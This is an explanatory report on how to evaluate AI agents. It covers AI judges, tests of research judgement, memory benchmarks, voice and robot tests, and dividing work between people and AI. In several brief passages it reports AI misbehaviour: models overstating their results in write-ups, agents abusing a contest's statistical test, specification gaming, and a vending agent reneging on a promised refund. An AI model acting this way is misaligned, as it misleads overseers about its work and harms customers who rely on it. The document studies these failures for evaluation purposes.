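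| Work judged | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People passed 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, and the judge passed about 43. Even if those 43 included all 15 that people passed, the other 28 or so were projects people had rejected, so at most about a third of the judge's approvals were right. A firm that sent out everything this judge approved would mostly be sending clients work they would refuse.

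The judge was much better at ranking the systems, and its order was close to that of the human raters (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order). It could therefore help a firm choose between two agents, but not decide whether to deliver a particular piece of work. It also overstated progress. Human raters passed Opus 4.8 about two and a half times as often as the older systems, while the judge passed it about six times as often.

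The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge fails because it has the same weaknesses as the agents that do the work. To spot GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, the judge had to open the 3D project and examine the shapes, and agents are still poor at using such software. The pass mark was also set on older work, which often had glaring faults, such as empty files. It may not catch a good-looking picture with a broken 3D model behind it.

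The worker-critic loop could have made matters worse, because work that an agent revises until an AI critic approves it may be more likely to pass an AI judge, whatever a client would think of it. The researchers could check this by having both people and the judge assess work made with and without the critic. Using a critic to improve the work is still sensible, since finding even half the faults means the delivered work can have fewer of them. A judge that misses the other half, however, may approve work that still contains them.

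Using AI to judge work is more defensible when the AI only has to check separate facts. Brand and Burnham consider it reasonable for APEX-Agents, where most answers are text and each rubric item is a specific claim. For GDPval, where graders must give an overall preference, OpenAI's automatic grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

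The same division would work for the bicycle report. A model can check whether the text gives the 2025 market share and whether the number matches the table. Someone who knows the bicycle trade should decide whether the recommendation is good enough to act on. If the firm uses an AI judge for whole reports, people should judge a sample of the same reports, including some the AI judge rejected, every time the model or scaffold changes.

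## Test open-ended work that has no quick check

A client can accept the bicycle maker's market report the day it arrives, but nobody will know for a year or more whether its advice to enter Germany was good. Even then, sales will also depend on rivals and the weather. Research and business strategy involve many decisions like this, where no quick test can tell a good choice from one that only looks good. High scores on checkable tasks are a poor guide to how well a model makes such decisions, partly because of how developers train models.

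### Why training favours checkable work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If training takes 10,000 attempts, a program that marks each one in a second can mark them all in under three hours, while an expert who needs half an hour for each would take 5,000 hours. This kind of training is hardly possible if the only real test is how a business does after a year.

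Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can easily verify answers in both fields, and Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. When a program can't check the work, developers can use people or other models as graders, but then a model learns to satisfy the grader. Graders can also be unreliable, as the AI judge was when it passed freelance work that people had rejected.

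Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that verifiability is a matter of degree. The paper claims that the usual training methods still work, though more slowly, on tasks that are harder to check, and that some of what a model learns on checkable tasks carries over to the rest. Measuring how much carries over requires tests of judgement.

### How to test judgement

The most familiar method is blind rating, in which experts grade a mix of AI and human work with the names removed. This stops them from marking work down because a machine produced it, but experts often disagree even about human work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of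 the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence, especially if the developer doesn't say how many papers it submitted.

Kirgis and colleagues propose a "shadow evaluation." The agent gets a research question whose answer people have found but not yet published, and those people grade its answer. The agent can't look the answer up, and graders who have spent months on the question are hard to impress with a confident summary. But the graders know that an AI did the work, and they may prefer the approach they chose themselves.

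One can also judge a decision by its result. This needs no graders, but it is slow, and luck can make a bad decision look good. It works best with many decisions, each with a forecast recorded in advance. If an agent gives each of ten ventures a 30% chance of success, about three should succeed.

The bicycle maker could combine these methods. Suppose its managers have chosen two of five new designs to launch next spring but haven't announced them. The agent and two analysts who don't know the choice receive the same sales data, cost estimates and comments from test rides. Each recommends two designs and forecasts sales for all five. Someone removes the names from the three recommendations and puts them into one template, and the managers grade them. A year after the launch, the firm compares the forecasts for the two launched designs with their actual sales. It can't learn how the other three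 would have sold, so a recommendation that differs from the managers' choice isn't necessarily wrong.

### METR's judgement tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours on checkable tasks. They also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

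In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such arguments have no answer key, so a test has to compare the model's scores with an expert's. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) focuses on "conceptual" questions, such as those about ethics or free will, on which people make progress by considering and debating arguments. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a dataset of this kind, which contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including correctness, clarity, strength and centrality. The model sees the position, the critique and the rating instructions, and gives its own seven scores. It does worse the further its scores are from the human rater's.

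For example, the position might be that the bicycle maker should enter Germany because sales there are rising. One critique is that only shipments are rising, while unsold bicycles pile up in the shops. Another is that the report gives the wrong opening date for a rival's Berlin office. Both may be correct, but only the first is central, and a model that can't tell the difference will score badly.

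A model scored on agreement with an expert can lose marks for a judgement that is better than the expert's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR had few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues tried shadow evaluations with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other looked for a way to detect changes in the character of the data fed into a model that analyses tables. The people who wrote the papers also wrote the questions for the agents, without hinting at promising approaches.

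Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional GPU credit, and full web access. The authors then graded the results as conference reviewers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the paper on tables 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

The agents could handle the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented processors and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own.

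But the agents gave up their best hypotheses too easily, settling for something weaker after poor results on small or artificial datasets. The persona agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but committed to a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unused.

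The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the faults that the human experts found later, but it listed the most damaging ones among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when the work needed new data or a new approach. The test on arguments measures this same difficulty in recognizing which points are central.

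The reviews suggest that models may be better at recognising bad research than at producing good research, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The scaffold is unlikely to explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when it attempted one of the questions in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents reported weak findings at great length, and both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit.

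### Research that comes with a score

Agents do much better when every experiment returns a number. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. Each step is one adjustment of the model's weights. The agents started from a recipe that takes 3,290 steps and knew that a better method existed. The best human entry takes 2,600 steps. Each agent had eight powerful graphics processors and no internet access.

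Training involves chance, so a recipe can succeed by luck. To claim a record, an agent had to train the recipe eight times with random seeds it could not change. The average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect added rules like these because agents in earlier experiments had abused the statistical test.

Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in almost nine days, closing 564 steps (82%) of the 690-step gap between the starting recipe and the human record. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found similar ideas. The models differed in how they ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run or took their own programming errors as proof that the idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique this way.

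Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed changes after other parts of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. Prime Intellect had told the agents that results varied slightly more than they did. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation instead of relying on the instructions, and most of those runs finished near the top.

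*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly, Fable introduced new ideas while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal changes, such as shortening the training schedule.

Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but neither fully solved the task. Both already knew of the human method, so their scores don't measure invention.

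Some models took part in more than one of these tests:

| Model | Speedrun: share of the gap to the human record | New training method: share of the human gain | Shadow evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 82% | 2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | – | Both papers rejected |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 15% | Nearly all the same failures, on one question |

Fable 5 did better than Sol in the speedrun and worse at inventing a method. The reversal may be partly due to chance. Prime Intellect found large differences between runs of the same model, so for most models it started at least three runs and continued the best one if it looked promising, which also raises the scores. But chance is unlikely to explain why Fable 5 did so much better on the speedrun than on the invention test. In a speedrun, many small improvements add up, and an agent can confirm each within hours. A new method may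 show no benefit until most of it is in place, so the agent has to decide with little evidence whether to persist.

The speedrun still tests a kind of judgement, since the agent has to decide which results to trust. Opus 4.8's main failing in the shadow evaluations was that it dropped ideas after weak tests, and the weaker models in the speedrun typically did the same. Fable 5 was much better at avoiding this, so it might do better in a shadow evaluation too. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test this.

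### Open problems are seldom open-ended

Two rejected papers are compatible with AI's recent solutions to famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. A famous open problem usually has an exact statement, and others can check a written proof step by step. Finding the proof may be extremely hard, but the solver doesn't have to decide which question is worth asking or what would count as an answer.

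A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cables joining all of a firm's shops. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published a method that uses random choices and whose expected running time grows in proportion to the number of possible links. For decades nobody found an equally fast method without random choices.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted their work on 23 November 2026. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

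People supplied the main idea in a recent series of records for elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are whole numbers or fractions, such as *x* = 3, *y* = 5. They can combine known solutions to produce new ones, and the curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others.

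Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of a curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. Finding more record curves can't prove that ranks are unlimited, so settling that question needs a different kind of idea.

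| Result | Who chose the problem | Who had the main idea | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning-tree algorithm | Computer scientists, decades ago | GPT-6.2 Astra | Khanna, Putterman and Song verified the proof |
| Elliptic-curve records | Mathematicians, who had long competed for the highest rank | Elkies, in 2006 | A computer can confirm that the listed solutions fit the equation and are independent |
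| Fable 5's speedrun recipe | The contest's organisers | Fable 5, with ideas similar to published ones | A fixed program trains the recipe and compares the average with the target |

The spanning-tree algorithm is strong evidence that a model can have an important new idea. Sol and Fable 5 failed to invent a training method, but GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than both, so their failure may no longer reflect what the best models can do. However, published successes don't show how many attempts failed. The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved very few of the open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom gave it.

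People also did more than routine checking. To simplify a proof, a mathematician has to see which parts matter, and both reviewers in the shadow evaluations complained that they couldn't tell which parts of the agents' papers mattered.

### Running a business

Running a business requires open-ended decisions, and the final result is unusually easy to measure, though it takes a long time to arrive. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take its owner no more than 20 minutes a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would alert equipment sellers to local governments' planned park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and also wrote a marketing plan and set prices.

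Mollick, who often evaluates business plans, would have been impressed to get this one from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. The model's estimate of the chance of success was 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped the trial before the launch because he was concerned that the business would take customers' money and give them poor service. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on didn't exist yet.

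The trial is therefore good evidence about planning but almost none about running a business. Mollick guessed that a few hours of human work a week could fill the gap. Three hours a week is 156 hours a year, compared with the four hours the original request allowed.

Measured trials have involved much smaller businesses and older models. In Anthropic's Project Vend (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It found suppliers and dealt with customers, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and passed up a $100 offer for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

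Andon Labs, which ran that trial with Anthropic, also built Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, a record at the time. But Andon Labs also found that the model had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. A real business could lose customers this way, so even a profit after a year is an incomplete test of judgement.

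### Faults the model did not notice

Mollick's other trial shows that work can pass every factual check and still be poor. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a literature course at Michigan that required 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate the course as something enjoyable that would teach people about poetry. The model researched Auden's notes and scholarship, wrote about each of the 35 major works on the reading list and built a website. It had other agents criticise every word and compare the claims with the sources. Mollick found no major errors and thinks the work would have taken people months.

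The first version was an accurate but dull fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, the model made a childish game in which the user had to ring bells. It also confidently explained a poem's rhythm and word choice without considering what Auden had said about them. The model did not identify any of these faults on its own, but it could correct each one in minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

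Mollick wasn't sure whether the problem came from the model, the instructions or a difference in taste. The original request was for a fun and engaging course, so vague instructions can't fully explain the dull version. The bells are harder to judge, because some users might have liked them. A blind comparison by a dozen readers would help separate one person's taste from a fault most people would see.

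### A lasting weakness or a delay

Naam's comparison of forecasts with work inside OpenAI and Google supports the more sceptical view, that AI will stay weak where success is hard to verify. Faisal, citing Naam, reports that the gap between one influential forecast and everyday use has roughly tripled since June. But models may still have improved over that time, with the forecast rising faster than their ability. Naam's data also don't separate poor judgement from vague requests and ordinary programming failures, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap is due to judgement.

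Todd replies that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. Models have improved steadily on a test of conceptual arguments since 2023, and Todd calculates that they will match human experts in the first half of 2028 if that trend continues. On a test in which models design experiments for AI research, progress sped up around the start of 2026. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

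These trends are evidence against a fixed limit, and METR's ratings of evaluation designs moved in the same direction. But each of Todd's tests turns judgement into a score. The experiment-design test, for example, measures how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Developers can train models on such scores, so progress may be faster on these tests than on decisions that nobody knows how to score. Todd also cites the growing sales of books written partly by AI, but sales don't show that the writing is good.

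Companies' own accounts of research are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's statement in June that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of its research. That percentage counts every decision equally, but in the shadow evaluations, the early decision to drop the most ambitious hypothesis mattered more than hundreds of later choices about how to run experiments. Faster research overall, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also doesn't show that a model chose the directions well.

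The evidence favours Todd where a model can learn from results within hours or days. Fable 5 handled noisy experiments far better than most other models did, a skill people would once have called research judgement. Todd's estimate that AI is only a couple of years behind is much less certain for choosing a question or recognising that finished work isn't good enough. The evidence there is a few cases without a trend, and in the most recent, Mollick's course, a person still had to see what was wrong.

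New shadow evaluations could show the trend. Each generation of models would need new, unpublished questions because the old answers soon reach the web, and the researchers would have to report every attempt. If the original authors began to accept a steady share of the papers, it would be hard to argue that poor judgement is a lasting weakness. Todd's case would look much weaker if they kept rejecting the papers while speedrun records continued to fall.

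## Test memory over weeks, real-time action and physical work

When Mollick told Fable 5.2 that its literature course was dull, the model fixed the course within minutes. An employee would also remember the criticism when designing the next course. Most jobs require this kind of learning, and many also require people to react immediately or handle objects. Tests on a screen usually leave out all three, because each task starts from scratch, the computer waits for the next command, and the tasks involve no physical work.

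### Weights, context and notes

An agent can hold information in three places:

| Place | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | General knowledge of the bicycle trade | Until the developer releases a new version |
| Context | This week's sales table and the analyst's corrections | Until the session ends or the context window fills |
| Stored notes | "This client counts cargo bicycles separately" | Until someone or some program changes them |

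Developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that the released model then learns nothing from its conversations.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes learning as an update from (*θ*, *s*) to (*θ*′, *s*′) after some experience, where *θ* is the weights and *s* is everything the scaffold stores. An employee's brain doesn't have this division. In the agents on sale today, only *s* changes. One reason to keep *θ* fixed is catastrophic forgetting, known since 1989, in which training a network on new tasks can overwrite what it learned from old ones. Another is that a safety evaluation of frozen weights may no longer hold once the weights change.

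### Memory in ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In 2024 the model saved notes during a conversation, mostly when the user asked it to, and the notes became outdated. In 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads past chats and writes a memory from them. A more capable version that followed in June 2026 revises entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can read a summary of the memory and correct it.

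OpenAI tests whether the memory recalls facts about the user, follows the user's preferences and stays current, and it reports improvement over earlier versions. A system could have all these useful abilities without getting better at writing market reports.

GPT-6 Astra handles long jobs in Codex differently. Earlier models summarised their work whenever the context window filled, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. OpenAI released this as an experimental option and planned to make it the default within weeks. But searching helps only if the agent has a reason to look, and a note such as "sales: 300,000" gives it no reason to check whether the figure meant shipments.

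### How much experience adds

A tester can find out whether a system learns on the job by running the same series of tasks twice, once with the system's memory intact and once with it wiped before each task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) used this method in six fields. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names and inconsistent price formats. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

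The measure of learning is the normalised gain:

(score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

Suppose an agent uses 12 of the 15 queries without memory, saving 20%, and nine with memory, saving 40%. If the maximum saving is 100%, memory has added 20 of a possible 80 percentage points, or 25%.

The best system achieved about that much across all six fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% with its whole history kept in context, and 18.2% with a notepad that it edited itself. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. This holds for most of their comparisons, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically, gained as much as plain history did (20.2% against 20.1%). Systems often stuck to an early mistake despite feedback that their answers were wrong. The models came out between December 2025 and April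 2026, and each series had only tens of tasks.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, tests something closer to a job. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments, done in order, in one professional role. For example, an engineer lists the known fixes for a processor design, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, patch the design, check its security and write a notice for customers. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items, before it gets the next assignment. With one chance to revise after feedback, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed the first assignment in 103 tasks, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28 (23.3%).

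It passed 86% of first assignments and between 66% and 85% of the later ones it reached. Experience did not raise its pass rate above that of the first assignments, but the later ones also have longer checklists. The benchmark can't measure how much experience helped, because every system kept its memory throughout. Its designers say measuring that would require a matched run with the memory reset before each task.

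The most encouraging results come from *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 text games invented so that models could not rely on what they had read. The rules are hidden and sometimes perverse. In one game, players earn promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Players tried each game five or ten times.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement from early to late attempts |
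|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Top human scorer | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five human scorers | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Li and colleagues stress that the top people reached higher peak scores than any agent. But they chose those people by peak score, which favours the people on that measure. Opus 5.5 had a higher average and improved about as much. Over a few hours of play, the best agents seem to learn about as well as good human players. Memory clearly mattered. In a simpler scaffold, Opus 5 improved by 11.4 points when it could reread complete records of earlier attempts and got 5.1 points worse when it could not.

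Whether full records or summaries worked better depended on the model. Kimi K3 scored highest with full records, but Opus 5 scored higher with two of the methods that condense experience than with full records. Summaries can also do harm. After one combination of ingredients failed in a game about making gems, Opus 5's guiding prompt gained a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

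The bicycle maker can run the same kind of test on twelve past weekly sales reports. An analyst corrects each report before the system writes the next, and the firm changes one rule after week six, such as how to count cargo bicycles. Here are some invented results, in minutes of correction per report:

| | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 | Weeks 7–9 | Weeks 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes wiped each week | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
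| Notes kept | 38 | 15 | 48 | 17 |

This system learns, but for three weeks after the change it does worse with its old notes than it would with none. Someone should therefore be responsible for reading the notes regularly and deleting what is out of date. Without stored notes, an employee has to repeat the same rules in every request.

### Whether notes are enough

*When Memories Get Good* argues that newer models are better at using notes and ignoring irrelevant ones, and expects ordinary documentation to help agents a great deal during 2026 and 2027. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, another posting of the same essay, acknowledges that notes give a model information but that a real gain in intelligence requires the next model.

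Others think this limit is the main problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram says that models are held back less by a lack of raw intelligence than by a poor grasp of new contexts. Lin says models should store this context in their weights, an approach that Engram sells. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* suggests that continual learning methods may be closer than most people assume.

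*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) gave an early demonstration in November. A model with 27 billion weights studied its own graded answers, edited some of its weights and tested the edits on practice problems. One edit raised its accuracy on new problems by 6.6 percentage points, and its accuracy rose over eight sessions without ever dropping. In one family of models, only the largest could do this, while smaller ones made no edit or made edits that damaged them. The method needs graded answers, so it doesn't yet help models learn things that nobody can grade.

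Which side is right depends on what a job requires people to learn. A rule about cargo bicycles can be written in a sentence, so notes are enough. A sense of when a chart is too crowded is much harder to write down, and Fable 5.1 failed to learn Epoch AI's house style even from many examples. That failure is evidence against relying on notes, but it doesn't show that updating the model's weights would have worked. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that updates weights, so their results don't settle the question either.

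### Calls, meetings and live games

Spreadsheets and turn-based games such as Slay the Spire stay as they are while an agent thinks, but phone calls and real-time video games keep going. This is one reason why high scores in turn-based games are weak evidence of whether an agent can playtest a real-time game, a job that current models fail on the Remote Labor Index.

Several commercial systems can now listen and speak at the same time, including GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0. A fair test of these systems has to measure both their timing and how well they do the task. *τ-Voice* (2026) simulates customer-service calls and checks the outcome of each. *DuplexWorld* (2026) also repeats tasks to see whether the agent succeeds every time.

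An agent's response time should be measured at more than one point. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) records when the agent starts to speak, when it first uses a tool and when it gives the answer. Starting before the caller has finished counts as an interruption. The benchmark also counts empty filler sentences, which make an agent seem quicker than it is. Suppose a shop calls a bicycle maker to ask whether a model is in stock. The agent says "Let me look that up" after half a second, queries the stock list after two seconds and answers after seven. Its seller could truthfully advertise a response time of half a second, even though the caller waited seven seconds for the answer.

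*τ-Voice* reports that an earlier test of turn-taking found that models interrupted at the wrong moments and rarely made the brief sounds, such as "mm-hm", that show a listener is following. In meetings, an agent must also work out who is speaking and who has authority. If the sales manager asks for an order of 500 frames and the finance manager says 300, the agent has to know which of them can decide. Most tests of voice agents have a single user, but in *μ-Bench* (November 2026) several people share one agent.

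For now, a firm can keep a person on the call and give the agent the work before and after it, such as preparing the customer's history and drafting the confirmation. In a live game, people can play and the agent can study the recordings.

When the action is predictable, a general model can instead write a fast program in advance and let that program react. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) tested this on simulated robots by giving agents reusable programs for movements such as pouring and stacking. The time agents spent on anything other than moving and observing fell by about 45% for Claude Fable 5.1, 38% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Agents also succeeded more often. Out of 100 matched pairs of attempts, there were 40 in which the agent succeeded only with the programs and five in which it succeeded only without them.

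### Robots and physical work

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI could not yet do basic housework through robots. By late November, two general language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, ranked first and second in the robot-control index in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every model built for robots. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so its headline figures should be checked against the underlying tests.

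The index ranks systems by how often one outscores another on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra has odds of about 100 to 1 against π0, the leading robot model of October 2024. Such odds don't require a high success rate, because a system that finishes 10% of tasks will reliably outscore one that finishes 1%. The success rates themselves are lower and harder to compare:

| Test | System | Result |
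|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 42 simulated two-armed tasks | GPT-6 Astra, with no robot training | 22.5% success |
| The same tasks | A robot model, Claude and code written by agents | 62.1 out of 100, with partial credit |
| RoboDojo-RC, hardest tasks on real robots | The top language model | About 10% finished |
| Household chores on a real robot | A robot model trained for each chore | 52% success |

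In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looked at camera images and chose one target position at a time for a robot's hand. It beat every robot model then listed but almost never succeeded at tasks that needed precision. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes the same gap between understanding a task and controlling the movement. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team of agents wrote a controller that could call both a narrow robot model and a language model.

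Playground reports that each task completed by the real robots takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Because only one attempt in ten succeeds, each attempt takes roughly three minutes and costs roughly $12. Playground forecasts that in a year robots will complete nine in ten of these tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each, so it assumes fewer failures but no faster or cheaper attempts. However, the forecast extends a trend of less than three months, and 281 points of the rise in that period came from two models released eight days apart. At the pace of the past two years, the top system would complete about a quarter of the tasks by then.

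Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. The best system now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier.

A robot that can do a household chore in a demonstration may still be too unreliable for everyday use. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 chores for robots, such as turning a sock inside out and using a key, and expected them to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* reports that the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the chores. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites a success rate of about 12% from Stanford's AI Index. The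 two rates cover different tasks, and Physical Intelligence had prepared for each of its tasks.

That preparation is much of what people contribute. Physical Intelligence says most of its work was collecting data for each chore, and the sock alone took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. According to *SimEX* (2026), agents that write robot code often depend on functions people have designed for recognising objects, planning movements and grasping.

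*RoboChallenge* (2025) argues that the real world always contains factors that a simulation leaves out, so a bicycle maker that wants a robot to pack bicycles should test it on a real machine. The firm should vary the bicycle models, the lighting and the position of the box, and count assisted attempts as failures. The time for each packed bicycle should include the failed attempts. Suppose a worker packs a bicycle in ten minutes, and the robot takes four times as long per attempt and succeeds 52% of the time. The robot will average 77 minutes per packed bicycle, and somebody will have to clear up after the failures.

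## Divide a job between people and AI, and measure the result

A firm that has tested a system on its own work can use the results to decide who does what. It can go through the job in this order:

1. List the stages, with what each one receives and what it hands on.
2. Mark a stage "alone" if the system has got it right on many varied examples, or if a program checks every result and mistakes are cheap to fix.
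3. Mark it "with checking" if the system often succeeds and a person can tell good work from bad in much less time than the work takes.
4. Give the stage to a person if the system usually fails, if checking takes almost as long as doing the work, or if the firm can't afford a single mistake.
5. Put a named person in charge of each join, with a short list of what must be true before the work moves on.
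6. Run the whole job this way several times, because stages that work alone can fail when joined, and change the marks to fit the results.

For the bicycle maker's market report, the division might look like this:

| Stage | Who does it | Why | Before the work moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find data | System, with checking | It searches fast but may miss a difference in definitions | Every figure has a source, a date and a definition |
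| Clean it | System, with checking | One wrong merge spoils everything after it | Totals match the sources, and "sales" means one thing |
| Analyse it | System alone | It got the growth rates right in 300 tests | A program recalculates the market shares |
| Chart it | System alone | Mistakes are easy to see and cheap to fix | Units and labels match the table |
| Write it up | System drafts the findings, analyst writes the recommendation | Nobody can check advice quickly | Text, charts and tables agree |

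In a job this small, one analyst should be responsible for all the joins, because someone who sees only one of them could easily miss that shipments had been confused with retail sales.

Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, describes four ways of working with AI. In instruction, a person gives one prompt at a time and learns from each response. This suits work whose rules an expert knows but hasn't yet put into words. Delegation suits tasks that are self-contained and well understood. In assistance, the system takes over the routine parts of demanding work. In co-creation, it contributes other points of view. A stage of a job can move from instruction to delegation once the analyst has put its rules into words. Weiss warns that people may then accept whatever the system produces, so someone should still review at least a sample.

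Checking a sample of reports can show that quality has slipped, but it doesn't protect clients whose reports weren't checked. If one report in 20 has a serious error, a review of ten random reports has a 60% chance of finding none of these errors. The firm would have to review about 60 reports for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

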